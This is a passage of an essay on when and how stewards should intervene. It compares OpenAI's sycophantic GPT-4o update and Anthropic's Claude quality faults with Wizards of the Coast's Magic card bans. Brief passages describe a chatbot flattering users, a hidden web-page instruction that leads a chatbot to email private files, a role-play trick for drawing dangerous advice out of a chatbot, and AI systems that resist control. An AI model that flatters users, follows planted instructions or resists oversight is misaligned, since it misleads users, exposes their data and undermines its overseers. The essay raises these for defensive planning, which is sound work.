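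Tests for sycophancy already exist. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same method produced the test scores, part of the improvement may come from the model learning what that method penalised. Independent graders at Surge AI found a drop of similar size, which makes this less of a concern.

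OpenAI widened its tests afterwards. An October 2025 addendum to the system card introduced evaluations for emotional reliance on the chatbot, after work with more than 170 mental health experts (OpenAI). In August 2026, when OpenAI updated the version of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, it also published safety evaluations, including some for mental health and for users under 18 (OpenAI). Users can also choose a personality. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) still gave dated entries in September 2026, but they list new features and fall short of the account of limitations that OpenAI promised.

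The promise to block launches is harder to check, because OpenAI does not appear to have described a case in which testers' unease alone stopped an update that users liked. Pressure to please users has continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

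### Claude users who noticed before the tests did

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, while Anthropic's evaluations showed no problem. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, confirms the decline and traces it to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault, on August 5, sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the first fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals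 Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)).

An average over all requests understated the problem for some users. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once that happened, their later messages were likely to go there too. So most users could truthfully report that Claude was fine while others kept getting bad answers.

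The evaluations missed this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Where Anthropic ran them also mattered, because a test that bypasses the live routing system cannot detect a routing fault, however many questions it contains. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's change. Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it find the first two faults (*Model output quality*, 2025).

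Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on its live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints. Something similar happened again within seven months. From early March 2026, users of Claude Code reported that it had become forgetful and less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. It found three causes:

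| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Why testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less by default, to save time | March 4 | April 7 | Tests showed only slightly worse results, but users valued quality over speed |
| A fault repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | March 26 | April 10 | Two unrelated experiments hid the fault from staff |
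| An instruction told Claude to keep its messages short | April 16 | April 20 | The first set of evaluations showed no decline; a broader set showed a 3% drop |

These faults were in the programming tool, whereas the 2025 faults were in the servers beneath it, so the earlier promises might not have prevented them. But in both years Anthropic tested something slightly different from what its customers used. It has since promised to have more employees use the public version and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

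Some users had gathered their own evidence. Rentier Digital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, a personal blog post, reports that an AI director at the chip company AMD published an analysis of 6,852 sessions on April 2, three weeks before Anthropic's explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that users felt Anthropic had dismissed their complaints.

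The volume of complaints was a poor guide to timing, though. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the anger on April 14, after Anthropic had fixed the first two problems and before it introduced the third.

### A graded standard of evidence

Under the earlier rule, a steward needs less evidence for an easy, reversible step than for a disruptive one. To work out how much less, the steward can estimate the odds of a problem from past experience and multiply them by Wald's running score.

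Suppose one update in ten makes a chatbot noticeably more flattering, or odds of 1 to 9. Independent graders compare answers from the old and new versions and choose the more flattering one. They will choose the new version 50 percent of the time if nothing has changed and 55 percent if the new version is more flattering. The middle columns show how sure the developer wants to be before taking each step and the score needed to be that sure. The levels of certainty are invented. The last column shows the average number of comparisons needed to reach that score if the update has made the chatbot more flattering.

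| Step | Probability of a problem needed | Score needed | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the release, or change a line of the system prompt | 20% | 2.25 | about 160 |
| Return everyone to the previous version | 50% | 9 | about 440 |
| Retrain the model, or remove a feature for good | 90% | 81 | about 880 |

For the second row, multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives even odds, or 50 percent. The developer can take the least disruptive step first and continue to collect evidence for the others. That first step will often turn out to be unnecessary. A harmless update has up to a 44 percent chance (1 ÷ 2.25) of reaching the lowest score at some point, which is tolerable only if the developer undoes the step when later results show the update is harmless.

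The same calculation can include expert opinion. Suppose testers feel that something is off in 60 percent of the updates that are too flattering and in 15 percent of those that are not. Their unease then multiplies the odds that an update is too flattering by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31 percent. On these figures, the unease of OpenAI's testers would have justified delaying the April update by a week or two to build a test for sycophancy, but not abandoning it. The delay would have done little harm because users already had a working model.

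OpenAI's response after the launch fits the graded standard better, because the company changed the system prompt first and began the slower rollback the next day.

### When reports should outweigh metrics

Reports from users or experts should outweigh a metric when they describe something the metric does not measure. OpenAI's approval ratings could not rebut a complaint about flattery, just as a test that bypassed the live servers could not rebut complaints about those servers. Before arguing about whom to believe, a steward can ask whether its metric would have changed if the complaint were true. If not, a good score is not evidence against the complaint.

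Reports also deserve more weight when other people can reproduce them. Anthropic credited its 2026 repairs to users who sent feedback or published specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. A programmer who supplies the request, the faulty answer and the time it arrived gives the company something to test. Although a single post saying that Claude "feels dumber" doesn't do this, a sudden rise in such posts is a good reason to look at what changed that day.

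Averages also mislead when harm is rare and severe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI estimated in late 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have shown such signs without ChatGPT. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, that share would be seven people, too few to move the average rating. A developer would have to read about 300 random conversations and find no example of a problem just to be 95 percent sure that it affects fewer than 1 percent of conversations. A handful of verified cases can therefore justify an inexpensive safeguard before any average changes.

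Organised complaints mislead because they make one piece of evidence look like many. Suppose each report is 1.5 times as likely if a problem exists as if it does not. Twenty independent reports would multiply the odds that the problem exists by about 3,300 (1.5 to the power of 20). If nineteen of them just repeated the first, the odds should rise only by a factor of 1.5. A campaign may still be right, and people who join one may have a real grievance, but its size mostly reflects how well it spread.

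Online complaints about GPT-5 suggested that users overwhelmingly wanted GPT-4o back, but Surge AI's blind comparison found a nearly even split. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o may have lost something that a single conversation based on a stranger's test question would not reveal. The complaints were good evidence that some people cared a great deal, but not of how many did.

A steward can guard against this by contacting a random sample of users, including those who have not complained, and asking for examples. It can also give more weight to reports that arrived before the subject became popular, since their writers had less chance to copy one another. A lack of complaints needs the same careful interpretation, because people who leave a service rarely file a report first, and outsiders who deal with a chatbot's output, such as teachers and reviewers, may have no feedback button.

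## When to act: scheduled reviews, emergencies and waiting

A steward with enough evidence to act must still choose a date. It can act as soon as it is sure, act only on dates it has announced, or keep to announced dates except in an emergency. Wizards of the Coast has tried all three policies for *Magic: The Gathering* since 2017:

| Period | When Wizards could ban Standard cards |
|---|---|
| 2017 to late 2019 | On announced dates, though it made an exception in April 2017 |
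| December 2019 to spring 2023 | On any Monday |
| 2023 to 2024 | Once a year, plus a date after each new set for emergencies |
| 2025 | Once a year, plus a few dates for emergencies, chosen to avoid tournament seasons |
| 2026 | On seven announced dates, six to nine weeks apart |

### The Felidar Guardian ban

Felidar Guardian, a card that cost about fifty cents, won games on the spot when combined with another card, Saheeli Rai. As Kotaku's *Magic* explains, Saheeli made a copy of the Guardian, and the copy removed Saheeli from the table and returned her, ready to make another. A player could repeat this to build up a large number of Guardians.

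On Monday, April 24, 2017, Wizards of the Coast left the card legal in Standard because it first wanted to see the effect of a new set, Amonkhet, which was about to go on sale. In the company's *April 24, 2017, Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2017), design director Aaron Forsythe wrote that he did not want to ban something that might turn out not to be a problem. He planned to look again a few weeks after the Pro Tour in mid-May.

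Wizards banned the card two days later. The company had released Amonkhet on Magic Online that same Monday, the first time a set had appeared there before going on sale in paper. Ullman (2017), in *Felidar Guardian Added to Standard Banned List*, reproduces Forsythe's explanation that two days of online play had settled a question he had expected to take weeks. The deck's win rate and popularity had risen, and its main rival had fallen behind. The deck with the banned card made up about 40 percent of the decks that won at least four of their five matches in Magic Online's Standard leagues.

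That 40 percent would be weak evidence by itself, because it depends on a deck's popularity as well as its strength, so the rising win rate was the better reason to act. A deck of average strength used by 40 percent of players would make up about 40 percent of the successful decks, and so would a deck used by 30 percent of players that won 55 percent of its matches.

The ban was very unusual. According to Hipsters of the Coast's *Emergency Banning Felidar Guardian Standard Effective April 28th 2017* (2017), Wizards had last added a card to an announcement after the fact in March 1999, to correct an oversight. Players were glad that the Guardian was banned, but Kotaku reports that they lost some trust in Wizards because of the two-day delay. A writer at Star City Games asked how many people had heard that nothing would change and then bought the deck on Monday or Tuesday for a tournament in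 Atlanta.

Wizards had good reason to wait for evidence and to act once it had some, but it made the mistake of scheduling the review for the day the new cards went online. A review one week later would have used the same evidence and still come well before the Pro Tour, and nobody would have bought a deck relying on Monday's announcement.

### Acting on any Monday

In December 2019, Wizards stopped announcing the dates of *Magic* bans in advance. Senior game designer Ian Duke said the company wanted to respond to problems sooner, according to Dot Esports. Attendance at large tournaments had fallen before a round of bans that autumn, and Wizards hoped to prevent a repeat. Duke expected to avoid bans just before major events where possible, but there was now a major event almost every weekend.

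Hipsters of the Coast lists 14 cards that Wizards banned from Standard on six dates under this policy. Ten of the bans came between June and October 2020. Players had to allow for a ban on any of about 175 Mondays, but nearly all of them passed without one.

Looking back in 2025, Wizards of the Coast called the policy "chaos". Players speculated about bans every weekend and demanded them every week, even while the metagame was still changing. Wizards also admitted that it "very rarely got the timing right", although the policy was meant to improve timing.

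The cards themselves probably caused some of the trouble. Hipsters of the Coast traces the bans of 2019 and 2020 to a jump in card strength that began with a set released in September 2019, and Wizards would have had to ban some of those cards whatever its schedule. The constant speculation is easier to blame on the policy, since players who know the date of the next ban announcement can ignore most rumours until then.

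Wizards still acts between scheduled announcements when a change would do little damage. A few weeks before its June 2026 announcement, it weakened the card Aquatic Subtlety in Alchemy, a format where it can rewrite cards, because a deck had exceeded the format's win-rate target (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2026). Weakening a card slightly rarely makes a whole deck useless, and Wizards can rewrite the card again if the change goes too far.

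### One date a year, with an emergency exception

Wizards returned to fixed dates in May 2023, after players complained that bans were too unpredictable for them to build decks with confidence. Wizards of the Coast (2023) promised to make most changes once a year, before previews of the autumn set. It also set a known date for emergency bans, the third Monday after each new set, which it reserved for "cards on the level of Felidar Guardian" and hoped never to use.

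After banning three cards to start the new policy, Wizards banned none in Standard for two years. That gave players the stability they had asked for, but problems built up. On June 30, 2025, Wizards banned seven Standard cards at once. One of them, Cori-Steel Cutter, was part of a deck that made up over 40 percent of the field at a Pro Tour. Klomparens and Klomparens (2025) wrote in *Banned and Restricted June 30 2025* that Wizards would have banned that card on any of its review dates, while the other six were part of the yearly clean-up.

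By then Wizards had also changed how it chose dates for ban announcements. In 2024 it scheduled them around new sets without accounting for tournaments. The qualifying season for Modern began in early August that year, but Wizards did not ban Nadu and Grief, two cards that players wanted gone, until August 26. Forster reports in *WotC admits MTG Banned and Restricted scheduling disaster, promise changes coming* that Wizards then promised to fit its dates around the tournament seasons. This meant fewer dates, and the next one after June 30, 2025 was November 24, 21 weeks later.

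### Vivi Ornitier: the decision to wait

Wizards needed a review date during those 21 weeks. After Standard's oldest sets left the format that summer, players built a deck around two cards, Vivi Ornitier and Agatha's Soul Cauldron. At the end of August, Brennan Roy won a 674-player Standard tournament with a fast red deck (Karsten, 2025, in *Metagame Mentor*), but Vivi decks took at least five of the top eight places. They did so again at the next large tournament, in Orlando, and players called for an emergency ban.

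In September, Wizards of the Coast replied that Vivi was "warping the Standard format and likely needs to go". It declined to ban the card immediately, but moved the next date forward by two weeks, to November 10. It gave four reasons for waiting:

- Players in the qualifying season had already bought cards and booked travel.
- The format was still changing, and the red deck was beating Vivi decks more than 60 percent of the time.
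- Surprise bans do lasting damage to players' confidence in their decks, while one or two dominant decks do short-term damage.
- Most Standard games, online and in shops, were much less distorted than top tournaments.

Wizards also said it calls an emergency a "Felidar" situation, after Felidar Guardian, a card it had banned off schedule. By 2025 the term meant a ban on a scheduled date other than the yearly one, and Wizards no longer planned to ban cards off schedule.

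Wizards banned Vivi on November 10. Klomparens, Klomparens and colleagues (2025) wrote that the metagame had been unable to adjust and that the red deck had not become a meaningful obstacle. The prediction behind the second reason had been wrong.

The 60 percent figure appears to come from MTG Arena, and it probably did not hold at tournaments. If half the field plays Vivi and the red deck beats it 60 percent of the time, the red deck needs to win only 40 percent of its other matches to break even (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50). Many players should then have switched to the red deck, and Vivi's share should have fallen. But at a third large tournament, in Baltimore, Vivi decks again made up more than half of the second-day field. Star City Games reports that the red deck's win rates at recent tournaments had been quite low. Vivi players may have prepared for the red deck, or tournament players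 may have been better with Vivi than the average Arena player.

The red deck's tournament wins were also misleading. Versions of it won two of the three large events, including Baltimore, but Vivi decks took most of the top places. A steward that judged the format by its winners would have thought players had found a counter to Vivi decks.

Wizards' concern for players with travel plans is harder to dismiss, because a September ban would have hurt them. But waiting also hurt tournaments. Star City Games reports that while Vivi was legal, attendance dipped at Standard events, including the qualifiers Wizards wanted to protect and the Standard Showdowns held in local shops. That dip also weakens the argument that the problem was mostly confined to top players. Star City Games gives no attendance figures, so outsiders can't compare this loss with the damage an emergency ban would have done.

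People also kept buying the deck. Some players faced prices of more than $400 for a competitive version, according to Kotaku. Wizards had at least told them in September that it would probably ban Vivi, which was more warning than buyers of Felidar Guardian got.

The wait produced some useful information. In September Wizards was unsure whether to ban Agatha's Soul Cauldron and thought the red deck might be the best in the format. By November it had decided to keep the Cauldron legal and to ban a card from the red deck, because it expected that deck to take over once Vivi was gone. It also banned Proft's Eidetic Memory, which it thought could keep the Vivi deck on top even without Vivi. If Wizards had made an emergency ban of Vivi alone, it might have needed to ban more cards soon afterwards.

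Wizards blamed its calendar for forcing it to choose between a surprise ban and a long wait, but never said that it should have made an emergency ban. Jadine Klomparens estimated that with more scheduled dates, Wizards could have acted after two months instead of three.

### Seven dates in 2026

The dates for 2026 were February 9, March 23, May 18, June 29, August 10, October 12 and November 30, though MTG Rocks (2026) listed slightly different dates for the fourth and last. The longest gap was nine weeks. A problem that became clear on a random day between the first and last dates would have waited an average of 25 days for the next date. Under the original 2025 calendar, a problem that became clear on a random day between June 30 and November 24 would have waited an average of about 74 days.

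More review dates are useful only if the steward is willing to let some pass without acting. Wizards made no changes to Standard in February, May or June 2026. On June 29 it banned Seeker of Skybreak in Pauper, because a new combination with that card could win extremely quickly and large Pauper tournaments were coming up. The same day, it decided to wait on The Fantasticar, a new card that had worried players of older formats, and it banned the card in Legacy six weeks later.

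### Badgermole Cub: acting before the season

When Wizards banned Badgermole Cub in August 2026, Klomparens and Klomparens wrote that Selesnya Offense's figures (a win rate above 57 percent and the second-highest play rate) were very similar to those of the Vivi deck when it was banned.

There was less tournament evidence than there had been for Vivi. Most competitive players had spent the previous two months on Modern, so Selesnya Offense had not been tested in any high-level events, and Klomparens admitted that the picture was "fuzzier" than usual. Wizards normally waits before acting on a new deck with a high win rate, so that opponents have time to learn how to beat it. It did not wait this time because opponents had already been facing earlier versions of Selesnya Offense for months.

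The tournament calendar also made it harder to wait. A qualifying season began on August 15, five days after the announcement, and ended on November 29, according to Star City Games' *MTG Promos And Dates For Remaining 2026 Regional Championships Revealed*. By Wizards' scheduled date of October 12, more than half of the season would have been over, and a ban then would have disrupted players mid-season, which Wizards had refused to do a year earlier. The first scheduled date after the season was November 30, so Wizards had to choose between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting up to 16 weeks.

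Wizards of the Coast then announced no changes to Standard on October 12 or November 30. That is consistent with the early ban having been a good decision, but it does not prove that the ban was needed. Players might have found an answer to Selesnya Offense without it, as they had to earlier Badgermole Cub decks. Because Wizards also weakened the two main rival decks in August, nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from removing the Cub. Standard could also have been mediocre without being bad enough for another ban.

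Pioneer offers a partial comparison because Wizards left Badgermole Cub legal there. In August, no Pioneer deck with the card had a worrying win rate or play rate, but Wizards banned it there on November 30. The later ban makes it somewhat more likely that the card would have stayed a problem in Standard, although the two formats have different cards and opponents.

Waiting to act on Vivi led to three months of a format that Wizards itself described as in poor shape. If Wizards had banned Badgermole Cub needlessly, there would have been no comparable evidence of the mistake. A steward that learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to act earlier and earlier.

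### Releasing an AI model in stages

An AI developer can make a change for some users before others, which Wizards cannot do when it bans a card. In a *staged release*, the developer gives a new model to a small share of users, waits, and extends it to more only if nothing has gone wrong.

In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, from the smallest in February to the largest in November. It looked for signs of misuse between releases. It could not take back weights that people had downloaded, so it had to wait before each release. A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw a version after releasing it.

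Each stage has to last long enough for a fault to appear. Suppose a serious fault affects one conversation in 50,000, and the first stage produces 10,000 conversations a day. The developer has to wait 15 days for a 95 percent chance that the fault has happened at least once, and somebody still has to notice it. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update reached all users about a day after its first release, which left little time to find problems among the early users before everyone else received it.

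Harm to people outside the system is harder to detect in a staged release, because it depends on how many people use the model. Suppose a full release would double a conference's submissions from 800 to 1,600. A release to a tenth of users would add about 80, which the organisers could easily mistake for ordinary growth, and a release to 1 percent would add 8. Waiting longer at the 1 percent stage would not make the harm easier to detect.

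For some harms, the developer could instead release the model to everyone in one place. If all the students in one school district get a new feature and those in a similar district do not, the developer can compare how much time teachers in the two districts spend checking homework. The teachers in the first district bear the risk, so the developer should ask their schools first. This would not work for an international conference, because its authors come from everywhere.

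Some harms also take months to appear, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill that people no longer practise. Few developers would hold back a finished model for that long, so they need to schedule reviews after full release to look for these harms.

### Review dates for models in use

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allow up to six months between required reviews, longer than the 21-week gap that Wizards came to regret. Both companies can act between reviews, and often do, but their schedules don't guarantee an earlier review of a harm that builds slowly.

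The best time for a review is after useful evidence arrives and before people commit to plans. Wizards reviewed Felidar Guardian before the useful evidence had arrived, but it reviewed Badgermole Cub early enough for players to plan around the decision. For a chatbot that many students use, a developer could review the past school year in early summer, when teachers know how it went and have not yet planned the next one. A change announced in October would force them to rewrite courses they are already teaching. For conferences, the developer should decide before authors start preparing their papers.

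The developer can still make small corrections at any time, as Wizards does in Alchemy. If it had to wait six weeks to fix a badly worded instruction, users would put up with the problem for no benefit. The calendar should cover changes that people have to plan around, such as removing a feature or retiring a model. Before a scheduled date, the developer can warn users about what it is considering, as Wizards did with Vivi. When it decides to change nothing, it can name the evidence that would make it reconsider, so that nobody mistakes the decision for a promise never to make the change.

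### When to skip the queue

A developer should act before the next review date if the harm is severe or permanent, the people affected cannot protect themselves, and the measure is reversible. Grok's sexualised images of real people met these conditions. A gradual loss of variety in writing can wait for the scheduled review.

Vivi Ornitier was a borderline case for an emergency ban. Nobody suffered serious harm, and players could switch to another format, but Wizards already thought the card probably needed to be banned, and its next scheduled review was many weeks away. If Wizards had scheduled reviews every six weeks, it would have had much less reason to consider an emergency ban. A developer that often needs its emergency exception should first check whether its reviews are too far apart.

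The developer should write down its criteria in advance, because a company under pressure can call almost anything an emergency, or refuse to call anything one. Wizards' criterion in 2023 was a comparison with a single famous card. Players could tell from it that the bar was high, but not whether Vivi had reached it. A developer could be more exact by publishing the levels that trigger immediate action, like those in the trigger table for a chatbot, and stating who may declare an emergency. If the law sets a deadline, the developer has to meet it regardless of its own review schedule.

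Emergency measures should also expire. In June 2025, Wizards suspended Cori-Steel Cutter in Alchemy until it could rewrite the card, so players knew the measure was temporary. Similarly, an AI developer could switch off a feature until the next review date and then have to justify keeping it off.

### Models that are replaced before people adapt

Waiting makes sense if people might adapt, but the time they need varies widely. Competitive Magic players are unusually quick to adapt. Four-Color Control, a deck that relied on a card from the spring 2026 set, was not ready for that set's Pro Tour, but by late May it was the second most played deck at high-level Standard tournaments. Even so, Klomparens and Klomparens wrote that exploring everything Standard has to offer can take months.

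Institutions adapt more slowly than players because they get fewer attempts. A Magic player can test a new idea twenty times in a weekend. A teacher can redesign a course about once a year, and STOC can try new submission rules only once per edition. Riot's one-month allowance for new champions would be far too short for a teacher or for STOC.

AI developers often replace a model within a year. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 less than four months after the flattering update. Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months and schools need twelve months to adapt. If every release restarts the waiting period, each model will be replaced before anyone can judge its slower effects, and the developer can wait indefinitely.

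Wizards avoided this mistake with Badgermole Cub. Players had used the card in a series of different decks, and Wizards counted its whole history against it when the newest deck appeared. A developer can do the same by counting time from a feature's first release and continuing the count through every later model that has the feature. It also needs to measure the effects the same way each time, since results from different tests would be impossible to compare.

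Because models are replaced so often, a developer can sometimes wait rather than intervene. If a harmful behavior appears in only one version and the next is due in three weeks, a rollback would make users adjust twice within a month. Wizards faces a similar choice when a troublesome card is about to leave the Standard format. But the developer has to test the next model before deciding to wait, because a behavior that comes from the training method or a popular feature will probably persist.

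## Choosing between a patch, a restriction and a rollback

A developer that has decided to act needs a measure strong enough to stop the harm without taking useful functions away from people who did nothing wrong. The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe. The times are approximate and assume a hosted model, since a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

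| Measure | Speed | What it can fix | Side effects | How easily the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Hours | Tone, habits, simple rules | May worsen unrelated answers | Very easily |
| Filters | Hours to adjust, weeks to build | Requests or answers that a program can recognise | Block some harmless requests | Easily |
| Limits on features or users | Minutes to days | Harm from one feature or a known group | Remove legitimate uses too | Easily, though some users may have left |
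| Rollback | About a day | Faults that arrived with the newest version | Loses that version's improvements | Easily, while both versions still exist |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Behaviour that comes from the weights | May change unrelated behaviour | Only by returning to the old weights |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Any further harm from the model | Everyone loses the service | Easily at first, but customers may have replaced it |

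The most thorough repair is also the slowest, so one problem often needs a quick measure to limit the harm and a slower one to fix the model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) calls these *containment* and *remediation*. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, the developer can disable the account at once, then spend weeks changing the model so that it won't help the next person. The paper notes that even then, training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

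When harmful requests are rare, a filter can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a filter blocks 90 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, or about eleven harmless requests for each harmful one. That may be acceptable for a filter against weapons advice, but probably not for one against bad language.

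If a few people cause most of the harm, blocking them is more precise than a filter. Suppose 50 accounts sent 800 of the thousand harmful requests. Closing those accounts would stop almost as many harmful requests as the filter did, and hardly anyone else would notice. But the 50 users may open new accounts, so the block may not last unless the developer verifies identities.

A rollback is a good choice when the latest version introduced the fault. It fails if the earlier version had the same fault, as happened when OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o that also flattered users. O'Brien and colleagues list withdrawing several versions at once as an option when the developer can't tell whether an older model is safe.

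### Preparing before something goes wrong

In a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what to do about a dangerous model after release. They sorted the possible measures into restrictions on users, frequency of use, capabilities and permitted purposes, with shutdown as the last resort.

Limits on how often something can be used are easy to overlook because they leave every feature in place. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly request limit, which makes it practical to run automated agents on its model. Journalists then discover agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the restriction several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls.

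The paper divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer decides what would trigger each measure, with a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. It also agrees on *fallbacks* with customers whose work affects people's safety. If the model becomes unavailable, these customers might keep special access, switch to an older model, use ordinary software, or hand the work to people. Contracts should allow for such interruptions, because a developer that has guaranteed constant service might feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back too soon.

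Withdrawing a model gets harder as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that thousands of products use.

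They are also unsure whether any of these measures would work against broad social harms, which is a serious limitation for a steward concerned with distortion. If a conference receives twice as many papers because thousands of researchers each used a chatbot to write one good paper, there is nothing recognisable for a filter to block and nobody to blame and ban. A frequency limit might help with people who submit dozens of papers, but it wouldn't affect the rest.

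Almost three years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. It called for standard plans for developers, businesses and regulators, regular exercises, and tools that can automatically return a system to a known safe version. Some companies have begun to plan for incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy from NVIDIA, which develops models as well as chips. The policy provides for reducing access to a model, rolling it back or discontinuing it, and for holding safety drills.

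AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, need a faster response because one could delete a company's files before anybody reads the alert. *AIR* (2026) therefore builds the response into the agent's operation. The software checks for incidents as the agent works, contains them, repairs the effects and tries to prevent a repeat.

The most drastic plans concern AI systems that escape human control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidents from cases where a system deliberately resists. For accidents, such as agents competing for resources faster than people can intervene, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These can be reset quickly, so a false alarm does little harm. For a system that resists, he recommends measures that escalate and stay in place until people verify that the threat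 is gone.

Gruetzemacher also warns that lifting containment before removing the cause recreates the conditions that led to the incident. The same applies to milder problems, so a developer that switches off a harmful feature for a month and then restores it unchanged should expect the harm to return.

### Entomb: three bans that missed

*Magic: The Gathering* has a long record of failed remedies, and the longest recent case comes from Legacy, a format for older cards. The Dimir Reanimator deck used the card Entomb to move a huge creature from the deck to the discard pile, then a second spell to put it straight into play. Both spells needed little mana, the resource used to play cards. The deck could also win in a more ordinary way, with low-mana creatures and spells that cancel an opponent's, so opponents who prepared for the huge creature could still lose.

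Wizards of the Coast first tried to weaken the deck by banning other cards. It banned Grief in August 2024, which The Mana Base's *Tis the Seasonal BR* described as nowhere near enough. Its December bans included Psychic Frog, another card the deck used (Wizards of the Coast, 2024). In March 2025 it banned Troll of Khazad-dûm, a large creature that players could include without filling their hands with cards they couldn't yet use, because it also helped the deck in the early turns.

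Klomparens and Klomparens (2025) explained that Wizards considered Reanimator a core part of Legacy and wanted to keep it in a weaker form. They hoped that without the Troll, players would have to commit to the huge creatures and accept the weaknesses of that plan. Wizards then made no changes to Legacy in June to give players time to adjust.

They did adjust to another fast deck, Oops! All Spells, whose share fell dramatically over the same period. But Dimir Reanimator remained the top deck, and Wizards banned Entomb in November 2025. Klomparens and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier bans had "barely fazed the deck". Entomb let players find whichever creature was best at the time, so they had little trouble replacing the cards they lost.

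Wizards had a sensible reason to leave Entomb until last. If one of the milder bans had worked, players would have kept a deck they loved. But more than 14 months passed between the first ban and the last, and by March 2025 attendance at Legacy events was falling. After the second ban failed, Wizards could have looked for the card shared by every successful version of the deck.

An AI developer can fall into the same pattern with filters. Suppose people get dangerous advice from a chatbot by asking it to play a chemist in a story. The developer blocks requests that mention chemists, so people ask for a pharmacist. The developer blocks that too, and people ask for a wizard. After two repairs like these, the developer should stop adding words to the filter and investigate why the chatbot gives advice in fiction that it would otherwise refuse to give.

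### Which half of a combination to remove

Some problems arise only when two components are combined, so removing either one would solve them. In Pioneer, the creature Amalia Benavides Aguirre grew whenever her owner gained life, and Wildgrowth Walker gave its owner life whenever she grew that way. The two effects triggered each other until Amalia was large enough to win the game. Sometimes the loop could not end, which made the game a draw. Wizards complained about these draws in an announcement quoted by Cards Realm.

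Wizards banned Amalia in August 2024. On November 30, 2026, it unbanned Amalia and banned Wildgrowth Walker instead. According to *Latest Magic Banned And Restricted Announcement Strikes Multiple Cards In Modern* (Hall, 2026), Wizards thought that decks based on gaining life now had enough other good cards to use Amalia fairly. The swap still prevents the old combination, though it is too recent to know whether Amalia will cause new trouble. It suggests that any steward could usefully ask whether banning the other half of a combination would take less away from people.

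The right intervention can change when the steward changes something else. In December 2024 Wizards unbanned Mox Opal, a card that provides early mana, in Modern. Players combined it with Underworld Breach, which lets them reuse spells from the discard pile, in a deck that could win on the first turn. Opponents were using well over half of their spare cards to stop it. In March 2025 Wizards banned Underworld Breach, which had been legal throughout, and left Mox Opal in the format.

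Banning one card in a combination works only if no other card can replace it. Nadu, Winged Wisdom, a creature from the 2024 set Modern Horizons 3, gave its owner a card each time one of their creatures became the target of a spell or ability. Players paired it with cards such as Shuko, which could target creatures without spending mana, and drew their whole deck. Wizards of the Coast banned Nadu. In the company's article *On Banning Nadu, Winged Wisdom in Modern*, the set's lead designer explains that banning Shuko would not have been enough, because players could have used Lightning Greaves or a similar card instead.

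The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that can read web pages and send email. A criminal might hide instructions on a page that trick the chatbot into emailing a user's private files. If email is the only way the chatbot can send anything out, the developer can require the user's approval for each message and leave browsing alone. If the chatbot can also post online, create calendar invitations and share documents, restricting email would have the same flaw as banning Shuko, because the criminal could still get the files out by one of those other routes.

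### Weakening the next problem in advance

When a steward removes the strongest strategy, the second strongest may take over. For this reason, when Wizards banned Vivi Ornitier in November 2025, it also banned Screaming Nemesis, a strong creature in Standard's fast red deck, Mono-Red Aggro.

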